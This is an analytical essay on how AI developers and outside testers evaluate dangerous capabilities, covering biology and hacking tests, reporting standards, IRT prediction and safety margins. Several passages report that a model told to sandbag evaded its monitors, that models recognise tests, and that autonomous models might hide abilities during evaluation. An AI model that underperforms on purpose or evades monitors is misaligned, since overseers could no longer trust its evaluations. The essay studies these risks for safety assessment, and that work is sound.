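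OpenAI reasoned the same way about hacking in 2026. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI had judged the previous generation, GPT-5.6, below that level. By September, when it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached Critical. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

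A company that no longer argues that its model lacks a hazardous capability has to rely on its safeguards, which can also fail. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026.

### Verdicts without explanations

In 2025 a website that tracks companies' safety practices published AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. Its main complaint was that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seldom explained why their results indicated safety, even when the scores looked high:

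- OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat the experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI said that the fourth was reaching saturation. The company described its models as "on the cusp" of the High threshold, without saying why o3 had not crossed it.
- DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no human scores for comparison.
- Anthropic gave thresholds for many of Sonnet 4's tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests mattered to the decision. It also pointed out repeatedly that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which does not show that Sonnet 4 was safe.
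- OpenAI said its models did not succeed often enough at professional-level hacking challenges to be dangerous. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say what score would have worried it.

AI Lab Watch also pointed out that Anthropic reused a set of biology questions after calling it saturated and no longer valid for ruling out the ASL-3 threshold. Anthropic had made that judgment in its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, but its report on Claude 4 said only that the new models scored below the threshold on that test.

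The second complaint was poor elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7, while METR had earlier measured 0.51 for the older Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic said the two sets of scores were not directly comparable. DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%. AI Lab Watch still thought Meta's model was not dangerous, so Meta's conclusion was right even though its reason for it was bad.

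AI Lab Watch chose its examples of poor elicitation for being striking, so they do not show how common the problem was. The complaint about explanations is stronger because anyone can check it against the reports. It applies least to DeepMind's hacking tests, where AI Lab Watch agreed that the scores were low enough to suggest safety and objected only that DeepMind had not said what would change its conclusion. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warned that inadequate benchmarks and too much faith in tacit knowledge could create a false sense of security about biological weapons.

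### The STREAM standard

Another response to thin reporting came in August 2025, when McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests in model reports. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and other organizations, and included a three-page template that a developer can fill in. The standard asks for six kinds of information:

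1. **Relevance to the threat.** The developer says which ability the test measures, how it relates to a route to harm, and what score would count as evidence for or against the ability.
2. **The test itself.** This includes the number and format of the questions, how their writers checked them, and how people or software graded the answers.
3. **Elicitation.** The developer identifies the version of the model, says which safeguards were active, and describes the tools, prompts and computing that the model had.
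4. **Performance.** Average scores come with a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs.
5. **Baselines.** The developer describes the people whose scores it uses for comparison, or explains why there is no human baseline.
6. **Interpretation.** The developer explains how the results led to its conclusion and what results would have changed it.

A developer could follow every item in STREAM and still have a poor test, since STREAM addresses reporting and does not set a minimum level of task coverage. But readers would have the information to notice the problem.

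### Four biology tests below the Critical threshold

OpenAI now treats its models as having reached most of the capability thresholds that its 2025 reports argued about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the verdicts from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026). OpenAI treats both GPT-6.2 models as Critical in hacking and High in biology and chemistry, and Astra, but not Sol, as High in AI self-improvement. A finding of limited ability therefore still matters, especially for the claims that neither model is Critical in biology and that Sol is below High in AI self-improvement.

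In biology, the Critical level concerns advanced work that could help someone design new threats. OpenAI introduced three new tests for it with GPT-6 Astra and kept a fourth. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for life-science research, lists the same four, along with four older tests of laboratory troubleshooting and biological knowledge. These are GPT-6 Astra's results:

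| Test | What the model predicts | Provisional threshold | Astra's best reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsid packaging | How well variants of a virus used in gene therapy assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| SHP2 protein function | How mutations affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus–ACE2 screen | Results of cell-entry experiments with viruses that could not reproduce | 0.75 | 0.45 |
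| Phage–plasmid co-evolution | Which mutations appear as a virus of bacteria evolves with its host | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

The first result is fairly close to its threshold of 0.600. A simple method based on an open protein model scores 0.288, and Astra got about three-quarters of the way from that score to the threshold. Astra had only ordinary processors, and an attacker with more powerful hardware might do better. Astra was much further from the other three thresholds. OpenAI set those after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says choosing them was difficult.

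OpenAI explains its inference most clearly for the SHP2 test. It believes that a low score "may indicate limited Critical capabilities" because the task is more constrained than designing something new. The inference would fail if existing biology software could make the predictions and the model only had to help with the rest of the work.

Refusals probably do not explain the low scores. OpenAI reports that a helpful-only version of Astra did slightly better than the ordinary version on two of the three new tests and slightly worse on the third. Deliberate underperformance is harder to exclude. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag in separate tests, the model could do so without the company's monitors noticing. Nobody told it to sandbag on the biology tests, but the fact that the monitors flagged nothing there is only weak evidence that it didn't. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed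 more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor. He thinks the GPT-6.2 models are probably not Critical in biology, but he is not confident.

The four tests also have a gap in coverage. All of them ask the model to predict experimental results, and none asks it to think of a threat, plan a project or run a laboratory. OpenAI acknowledges that it needs to refine the tests and cover "additional risk pathways". Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes several additions in the November card that begin to fill the gap:

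- Bio-Probe asks the model which hypotheses an experiment will support. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics.
- EUREKA-Bench asks it to invent new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology, and scores accuracy and novelty separately.
- A simulated laboratory asks it to carry out several weeks of work on harmless organisms, including recovering from mistakes. OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for this test.
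- Two experts in pandemic science tried to get sensitive ideas about existing and new threats from a version of the model without biological safeguards.

OpenAI calls the first three exploratory, and without an agreed threshold, a low score on them cannot rule much out. The experts reported that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". But they were told to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as an adversary without specialist knowledge would. A skilled biologist might get more from the model by supplying part of the idea, and seems more likely to pursue a new threat.

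### How quickly the tests have worn out

The four tests replaced two interim tests, one on protein binding and one on designing DNA sequences. OpenAI was using those two to help assess the Critical level in June, when its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) concluded that this earlier research model was High in biology but below Critical. By September, OpenAI had decided to retire both.

The binding test gave a model five similar candidate proteins without telling it that exactly one bound to the target. GPT-6 Astra and its helpful-only version both scored 0.0%. Picking one protein at random would score 20%, so zero is suspiciously low. Astra may have named several candidates or none, in which case the score is weak evidence of whether it could recognize the most promising one. OpenAI also found a fault that could raise scores. Some interim versions of the model inferred that there was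 only one binder from an identifier in the test software that contained "single_true".

In the DNA test, another AI system scored the designs by predicting how well they would bind. OpenAI worried that better models might learn to imitate that system's mistakes, and decided to focus on tests based on laboratory data.

So part of the evidence behind the June verdict came from tests that OpenAI no longer trusts. The verdict may still have been right, because GPT-5.6 Sol, a later general-purpose model, scored below the thresholds on the replacement tests for which OpenAI reports the model's results. But GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had extra training in the life sciences, so Sol's scores are an imperfect guide to how it would have done.

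The thresholds for the retired tests also changed. The June card set them at 50% for binding and, for DNA, an 80% win rate against a freely available design program. According to the September card, OpenAI had used 30% and 90%, based on a survey of 20 experts. Astra scored 0.0% and 11.27%, far below both sets of thresholds, so the change did not affect its result, but it does suggest that the thresholds were rough judgments.

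OpenAI justified the original 50% threshold by saying that errors compound over the many steps of a biological project. If each of five steps succeeds half the time, all five will succeed only 3% of the time. But if failures are easy to spot and someone can try each step up to three times independently, the chance rises to 51%. The argument supports a fairly high threshold, but the right level depends on how hard it is to repeat a step.

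Older tests have become less useful because models now score too high on them. On TroubleshootingBench, Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% after an adjustment for refusals, against an expert threshold of 36.4%. OpenAI thinks the benchmark may be near saturation and is considering retiring it. It has already retired its internal capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench, the hacking tests it used to assess the High level.

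New hacking tests may not stay useful for long either. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to exploit known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, though part of that score may come from memory. In one task, the model failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published one and used that. OpenAI built another version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. On another benchmark, OpenAI found that the public grader did not always correctly identify which flaw a model had triggered, which artificially capped scores. A developer might therefore have attributed a low score on that benchmark to the model's limits when the grader's errors had caused it.

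### What Anthropic still claims its models cannot do

Anthropic sets separate capability thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and new ones (CB-2). *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, lists CB-1 as likely crossed. In this area, Anthropic now argues only that the model falls short of CB-2, the level at which a model could give a well-resourced team the rare expertise needed to develop a new weapon.

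Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) updates the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A company can change whether a model falls below a threshold by redefining the threshold, even if the model's score stays the same, so "below the threshold" may not mean the same thing before and after August.

Axios quotes Anthropic as saying it was "less confident" about an unreleased model, Model 2, than about earlier models because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Models have reached the maximum scores on these tests, so the results cannot show whether Model 2 is slightly or much more capable than its predecessors.

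In its analysis of misalignment, Anthropic also claims that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. The limitations it lists include that the models might be better at this than it believes, that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognize tests more often than it thinks. It separately claims that its threat modeling is sufficient, which the tests cannot establish.

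An outside *Review of the CB risk determination* examined Anthropic's conclusion that the later Claude Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2. The reviewers agreed it probably hadn't but thought the finding depended too much on a few people's judgment. Most of the evidence came from red-teaming exercises in which the model failed to provide good strategic judgment, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical advice. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

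The reviewers also questioned an automated test that involves modeling and designing RNA sequences. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had a two-hour limit on tool use and one million tokens. The reviewers put the price of the tokens at $50 and the wage of a suitable researcher at $150 to $250 an hour. They estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources, although their figures for tokens and wages alone give 6 to 15 times. They asked for a larger token budget or a plot of score against budget. The request is reasonable, because AISI found that scores on some hard tasks kept rising well beyond one million tokens.

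### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI let SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on 17 November 2026. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access on 26 October and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

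The variants used the same model but had different safeguards. One had OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off but kept the refusals trained into the model. A "railfree" variant had neither the filters nor the refusals, and others had the full protections ordinary users would get.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, the variant without filters scored about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6% on the full set of questions. It scored about the same on a revised version that is harder to solve with shortcuts, so shortcuts are unlikely to explain the result. Both scores were roughly three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra's. The model also improved slightly on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test but did worse on two tests of molecular and specialized biology. SecureBio found no "distinct step change" in biological ability. It warns that these scores exclude refused questions, so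 they do not measure how much help a user would get with the safeguards on.

Two longer tests required the model to act as an agent. In the first, it had to reproduce biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and the railfree variant reached 77.9% to 106.6% of the published performance, depending on the task. In the second, it had to evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The railfree variant scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%.

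None of these results is a low score in the ordinary sense. The knowledge tests can show that the model far outperforms the experts, but they are now too easy to support a claim that it lacks an ability. The model did not improve sharply on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had also placed below Critical, and this gives some support for placing it below Critical too. But this argument relies entirely on the earlier classification and would repeat any mistake in it.

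SecureBio's most important finding was that, with the filters off, the first variant refused only 2.1% of requests in the DNA-screening test. Earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request. The filters had blocked these requests throughout, but an attacker might get around them, and OpenAI can switch them off for trusted users. SecureBio, an outside tester, had 18 days from first access to final report, and it found the fault in time for OpenAI to fix it before the release.

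### What companies have changed since the criticism

OpenAI has responded in practice to several of AI Lab Watch's complaints. In the GPT-6.2 card, it groups its biology tests by whether it used them to assess High capability, to assess Critical capability, or only for information, so readers can see which low scores the decision depends on. It also gives thresholds for the Critical tests and says who helped set them. In the *GPT-5.6 August Update*, OpenAI says it tests capabilities at the highest reasoning effort "to get an upper bound", though the result is an upper bound only for the methods it tried.

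The GPT-6 Astra card also reports much of what STREAM recommends. For TroubleshootingBench, it gives the number of questions, explains how scientists wrote them, and says that 12 independent experts provided the baseline. For the new Critical tests, it describes the data, the tools and the results that would cross each threshold. But these thresholds are provisional, and they do not determine what OpenAI should conclude if a model crosses one and misses the other three.

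Anthropic has let outsiders examine some of its reasoning. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. It also criticized the rigor of the argument. AI Lab Watch had made much the same complaint about the industry in 2025, but METR could check the argument against unpublished material.

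Outside review is still patchy. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review of the August report but had not done so. Anthropic gave outside testers a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to examine risks such as those from autonomous behavior, but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risks. The reviewers of that decision suggested that an assessor could at least see all the private evidence, ask questions and publish a conclusion.

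## How much coverage supports a finding of inability

Even with a year to test GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio could not have tried every biological task that might matter. A finding of inability therefore always extends beyond the tasks testers ran. They can justify applying the finding to untested tasks by testing easier abilities that the dangerous task requires, by using other models' results, or by rating what tasks demand and predicting how the model would do on new ones.

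### Precursor tasks

A precursor is an easier ability that a model must have before it can have a dangerous one. If the dangerous ability really requires the precursor, a model that lacks the precursor also lacks the dangerous ability, even on tasks nobody has written yet. Precursor tasks are usually safer to run and less likely to produce a score of zero for every model. Balesni and colleagues similarly suggest breaking tasks that are too hard for current models into smaller steps. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes that developers replace their differing capability thresholds with a shared list of precursors.

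To check whether a precursor is necessary for a dangerous ability, testers can look at models that already have the ability. If one of them clearly lacks the precursor, then the precursor isn't necessary. If none clearly lacks it, that is usually only weak evidence that the precursor is necessary, because few such models exist and their developers train them in similar ways.

A capable model may also fail a precursor task by mistake. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, describe a formula from educational testing that gives each question a "slip" probability, the chance that someone with all the required skills still gets it wrong. If the slip probability is 10% and mistakes are independent, a capable model will fail five precursor tasks in a row once in 100,000 tests. But if all five share a confusing format, it might fail them all 10% of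 the time. Jo and Wilson argue that AI models' errors often have shared causes, such as wording or sampling settings, so it is safer to vary the format and wording of precursor tasks.

Developers also use precursors as early warnings about future models, which requires more assumptions. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart point out that the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability must be large enough for a test to fall inside it. Suppose the precursor appears at 10 units of training compute and the dangerous ability at 20. A developer that tests at 8 units and again at 32 will find neither ability in the first test and both in the second. Testing at every doubling would catch the precursor at 16, before the dangerous ability appears.

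Testing more often does not help if the precursor ability and the hazardous ability appear together. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, warn that a third factor could produce both at once, or a better elicitation method could suddenly improve both. Failing a precursor test is therefore better evidence about the tested model than about its successors.

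### Predicting from other models' results

Designers of standardized exams use item response theory (IRT), which places test-takers and questions on one scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, an AI model of ability *a* succeeds on a task of difficulty *b* with probability 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). This is the formula we used earlier to show how a floor effect arises.

Researchers start with a table showing which models solved which tasks, then find the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit it. They can estimate a new model's ability from a few tasks and use the formula to predict its results on the rest. If the model's ability is 1 and a task's difficulty is 4, the predicted success rate is about 5%.

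*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) applies this formula to AI agents and reports an AUC of 0.937. AUC is the chance that a method gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. However, the researchers used these same results to fit the formula, and predicting new ones is harder.

Some versions add a "discrimination" value for each task, which multiplies *a* − *b* and describes how sharply success depends on ability. A discrimination of 2 lowers the 5% prediction to 0.2%, while a discrimination of 0.5 raises it to 18%. A prediction of near-certain failure can therefore depend heavily on this value, which is hard to estimate for a task few models have solved.

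Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, tested how well a model's answers to a few questions predict its scores on others. They collected 65 models' answers to 109,564 questions and used a version of item response theory (IRT) with several abilities per model. The method used a new model's answers to only 16 questions to predict its scores on 112 other sets of questions, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points.

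That accuracy is impressive for comparing ordinary models, but it gives limited support to a finding of inability. A 7-point error matters far more when the predicted score is zero than when the true score is 60%. The method also relied on knowing how difficult the 112 sets were, because 55 other models had already answered them. Testers have no such results for a dangerous task that nobody has run on any model.

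IRT also provides little information about how difficult the hardest tasks are. When no agent has solved a task, the results show that it is hard but not how hard. *CWE-bench* (2026) fits the Rasch model to AI agents' results on 250 defensive security tasks. The strongest agent's estimated ability is below the difficulty of 66 of them, with a 95% interval of 48 to 78. The model therefore gives the agent less than an even chance of solving each of those tasks, which doesn't mean that the agent can't solve them. If a task's difficulty is one unit above the agent's ability, the predicted success rate is still 27%.

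### Rating what a task demands

Testers can also estimate a task's difficulty from its content. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 scales for the demands a question can make. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. A language model rated 16,108 questions on each scale, from 0 to "5 or above". The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions and defined a model's ability on each scale as the difficulty level at which the model succeeds half the time.

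In one example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. Predicting failure this way is attractive for hazardous tasks because testers could rate a task's demands from a written description without running it.

Two other studies predict results on new tasks in related ways. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) estimates the difficulty of programming tasks from their instructions, code, tests and reference solutions. *Beyond Scores* (2026) links each question to a set of narrow abilities. The table gives their AUCs, which are only roughly comparable because the models and tasks differ.

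| Study | New questions from familiar benchmarks | New types of task | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Ge and colleagues | 0.76 to 0.84 | Not tested | 0.70 and 0.74 |
| *Beyond Scores* | Above 0.81 | Not reported | 0.77 to 0.81 |

All three methods do much better than guessing, even on new benchmarks. But an AUC of 0.75 means that the method ranks a failure above a success a quarter of the time. When Ge and colleagues gave IRT the results on the new benchmarks, its AUC was about 0.91. Much of the error therefore came from estimating difficulty from content.

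The averages also hide a problem with the more advanced models. On new benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues' AUC fell only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, which reasons at length before answering. They think one reason is that the data contained too few very hard questions. Even at level 5, the best models' success rates were well above 0%, so the data did not show where those models would start to fail consistently.

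*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares an ability profile to knowing that an athlete can clear two metres in the high jump. That height lets us predict failure at three metres, whereas knowing that the athlete cleared 85% of past attempts would help little. The paper's own 19,535 questions don't cover the top of the scale, because none reaches level 5 on any of the eight abilities measured.

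A profile supports a claim of inability only if strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. Prunty and colleagues tried several assumptions about whether it can on 20 simulated models whose abilities they knew. When they assumed that performance depends mostly on the weakest ability, their method recovered the abilities fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.84. But they had used the same assumption to generate the simulated results, so the test does not show that real models work this way.

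The paper also profiled six real models. Their profiles had broadly similar shapes except on planning and mental simulation, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 and the next best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 2.37. If a safety argument had relied on weak planning in the earlier models, a single release could have made that argument out of date.

### Checking the predictions

Before testers use a prediction method on tasks they can't run, they should test it on tasks they can. Suppose a suite has 12 task families. The testers set one family aside, fit the method to the other 11, write down a prediction for each task in that family, and only then run those tasks. They repeat this for every family.

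The errors that matter most for a claim of inability are successes on tasks where the method assigned success a very low probability. If it predicted a 1% chance of success on each of 200 tasks, we would expect about two successes. Six would suggest that the method underestimates the model, and six in one task family would suggest that it missed a whole skill. An average error or an AUC could hide these errors.

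The number of families also limits the conclusion. Even if the method makes no serious error in any of the 12, it could still fail on up to 22% of similar families, according to the zero-success bound. Families missing from the suite may differ from these 12, in which case the bound would not apply to them.

Testers should also hold out their strongest models, because a method fitted to weaker models may work badly on a stronger one, and a model about to be released is often stronger than any the method was fitted to. They also need results from enough other models. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, predicted full benchmark scores from small sets of questions. Their methods were generally more accurate than existing ones, but not when fitted to results from very few models. A new suite of hazardous tasks may well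 have results from only a few models.

### Safety margins and expiry dates

A model just below a capability threshold may cross it if someone finds a better prompt. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, stresses that models should not accidentally reach a threshold before stronger safeguards are in place. A finding of inability therefore needs a safety margin, with the measured ability far enough below the threshold that better elicitation would not bring the model up to it.

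Past improvements from better elicitation give some idea of how large the gap should be. Barnett and Thiergart report that new agent software from a project called Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on the hacking test from 5% to 71% with a single attempt and to 100% with several. On the IRT scale, going from 5% to 71% is a gain of about 3.8 units. The same gain would raise a success rate of 0.5% to 19%, but a rate of 0.05% to only about 2%.

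If the threshold were 10%, a model scoring 0.5% would therefore reach it with a gain of that size. Showing directly that the rate was below 0.05% would take about 6,000 tasks without a success, which is rarely practical. Easier tasks can help, because a model far enough below the threshold should also do badly on tasks somewhat easier than the threshold requires.

The calculation assumes that better software adds about the same amount to a model's ability on every task. Ge and colleagues found some support for this by giving each model and each piece of agent software its own ability score and adding the two. The sums predicted results for combinations left out of the fitting almost as well as IRT fitted to those results. Ge and colleagues warn that this method may stop working as companies train models to use particular software. The gain in the Naptime case may also be unusually large,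 since newer models may depend less on special software.

A margin shrinks over time, so a finding of inability should have an expiry date. It should also lapse early if:

- better agent software or a new tuning method becomes available;
- prices fall enough for an attacker to afford a much larger token budget;
- the model gains new tools, such as a browser;
- someone steals or publishes its weights.

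Expiry dates don't work well for models with downloadable weights, because the developer can't recall the weights when the finding lapses. The original margin would have to cover every improvement people might make for as long as they use the model.

### Whether tests can set an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities, because there is no principled way to show that testers have brought out its best performance. More training, better software or a new way of using the model could always let it succeed where it had failed. A model that narrowly fails at every part of a task might even learn what it needs from the material it reads while working.

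Evaluators have had a similar debate about the "evals gap", the difference between the tests safety policies rely on and the tests that exist. Those who think it can close point out that much of the missing work is straightforward, such as writing more tasks and trying more ways to elicit abilities. Critics reply that nobody has said what closing the gap would mean, since no set of tests can rule out every future technique.

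Testers could make forecasts with stated limits instead of giving absolute guarantees. They might say, for example, that they are 95% confident that an attacker who spends $1 million over four years could not raise a model's capabilities above a given level. Barnett and Thiergart partly accept this approach for misuse by people, because misuse depends only on the abilities that people can bring out. Testers would have to be better than attackers at finding those abilities, perhaps by using versions of the model that attackers can't get. They lose much of that advantage if the weights are public, and they may never have it against a government.

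The Naptime case shows why the limits need to be precise. The original 5% might have been a fair bound on what amateurs could get from the model with the software then available, until the new method became public. It was wrong from the start as a bound on what a skilled team with time to build its own software could get, because the model already had the ability and such a team could bring it out.

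Testers can also check whether their bounds hold. One team could publish a bound for a stated budget and period, and a separate team could then use that budget to try to exceed it. If the first team claims 95% confidence each time, about one bound in 20 should fail. Five failures in 20 would show that the team was badly overconfident. This check would take years and many models, and a good record with old models might not carry over to new ones.

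The answer is much weaker for AI systems that act on their own. The limits describe what a person could get a model to do, but a model acting on its own might use abilities that no tester found or that it deliberately hid during the test. Barnett and Thiergart add that tuning can't reliably bring out skills beyond those of any human, because nobody has examples to train on. Their objection therefore seems right about absolute bounds and about autonomous systems. For misuse by people, a bound for a specified attacker, budget and period can be reasonable if the testers had better access than that attacker could get and put in more effort than the attacker could.

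### A worked case

Suppose a developer wants to show that its new model can't take over a company's network without human help. Users can reach the model only through the developer's servers. The developer is worried about small criminal groups that use public agent software and can spend $1,000 on tokens for each target. The developer's policy sets the threshold at success against 10% of mid-sized companies' networks.

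The testers list seven skills and write 20 tasks for each of five of them. They use a helpful-only version of the model, allow $1,000 of tokens per task, and tune the model on separate practice tasks.

| Skill | Practice tasks used for tuning | Solved before tuning | Solved after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding new flaws | 80 | 7 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Exploiting known flaws | 80 | 14 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
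| Moving between machines | 40 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Avoiding defenders | 0 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Planning and recovering from errors | 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Deceiving staff | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Entering through a supplier | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |

The model did badly at avoiding defenders, but its tuning data contained no practice at this, so the low score is weak evidence of inability. Its score of zero on moving between machines is more useful evidence because the model had relevant practice. Still, a model with a success rate exactly at the 10% threshold would fail all 20 of those tasks 12% of the time.

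The testers therefore add 20 easier precursor tasks, in which the model moves between only two machines. The tuned model solves six, and giving it more tokens does not raise its score. Four other models, which can take over whole networks, each solve at least 17. This gives some support to the claim that the easier skill is necessary for the harder one.

Results from 30 other models put the difficulty of the easy tasks at about 1 and that of the full movement tasks at about 5. Solving 30% of the easy tasks implies an ability of about 0.15. A model would need an ability of about 2.8 to solve 10% of the full tasks, and at that level it would solve about 86% of the easy ones. If the tasks are independent, its chance of solving six or fewer easy tasks would be less than one in a million. The low score on the easy tasks is therefore much stronger evidence of inability than the zero on the full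 tasks, as long as the difficulty ratings hold for this model.

Six successes out of 20 could come from a model with a true success rate of up to 51%, which would put its ability at about 1.0. That leaves a margin of 1.8 units. Over the past year, better software and larger budgets raised older models' ability on these tasks by about 0.2 units a month. At that rate, the margin would last about nine months, so the testers set an expiry date six months away. A gain as large as Naptime's would eliminate the margin at once.

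The testers also try to predict the model's score on each tested skill from its scores on the other four. They predict that the model will exploit 8 of the 20 known flaws, but it exploits 16. Because the error is so large, they decide not to predict results for the two untested skills.

One of those gaps weakens the argument only slightly, because a model that deceived an employee would still have to move between machines to take over the network. But an attacker who entered through a supplier might get direct access to the most important machine. The testers can't rule this out, so they exclude entry through a supplier from their claim.

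The strongest claim that the evidence supports is roughly this:

> Over the next six months, a small criminal group is unlikely to get the model to take over 10% or more of networks like those tested. This assumes that the group reaches the model through the developer's servers, that it spends at most $1,000 per target, and that the attack requires moving between machines, which the model must do itself.

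The claim does not cover attacks through suppliers, stolen weights or people who can move through a network themselves. The model exploited 16 of the 20 known flaws, so it could help a skilled intruder, and the developer would need safeguards against that use.
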